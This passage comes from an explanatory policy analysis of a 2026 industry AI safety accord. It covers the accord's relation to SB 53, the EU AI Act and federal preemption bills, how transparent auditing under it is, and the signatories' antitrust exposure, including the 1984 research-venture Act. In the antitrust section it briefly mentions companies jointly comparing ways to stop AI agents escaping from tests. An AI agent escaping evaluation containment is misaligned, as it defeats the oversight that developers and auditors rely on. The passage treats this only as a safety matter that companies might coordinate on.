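The accord has not replaced any law so far. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act still apply to the signatories, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Federal bills that would override state laws are a greater risk to binding rules than the accord is. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* criticises a leaked draft from Anthropic that would override a significant amount of state law and appears to make it very hard for the government to block a model. Amodei replied to similar criticism by pointing out that he had publicly argued for giving the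 government power to block releases.

On balance, the accord is a reasonable way to try out auditing, but a poor replacement for a legal duty. Congress is considering compulsory outside reviews in the FRONTIER Act, and would benefit from knowing how much access auditors received, what companies redacted and which problems they fixed. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish this information, but the companies could agree to release it, and their willingness would be a good test of whether they see the accord as a first step.

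### Do the signatories' meetings have antitrust protection?

The promise to meet regularly does not itself give antitrust protection. Trump cannot create an exemption by signing the accord, as the ruling against the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* showed, and the Schiff–Banks bill has not passed.

The FTC looks unlikely to bring a case against the accord itself. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's leaders. He attended the December meeting, although he had dismissed the companies' earlier request for an exemption as "moat-digging". The Justice Department, the states and customers could still sue. Four of the six signatories are already defendants in *Buist*, and if that case proceeds, the plaintiffs could ask for records of the meetings.

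Much of what the accord requires involves little antitrust risk. Each company can hire its own auditor without agreeing anything with a rival, and Holland & Knight makes the same point about resident evaluators. If the companies compared ways to stop agents escaping from tests, courts would probably apply the rule of reason. The risk would rise if the six companies agreed to hold back any model that an auditor had not approved. Because antitrust law also covers collusion between buyers, they should also avoid agreeing on what to pay auditors or jointly refusing to hire those who insist on publishing their findings.

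The 1984 Act could limit damages if the companies agreed in writing to set up a joint research project and notified the government within 90 days of that agreement. If the accord itself counted as the written agreement, which is doubtful, the deadline would be 28 December. The Act's separate protection for standards bodies would be harder to get, since a private meeting of six large companies lacks open procedures and a balance of interests.
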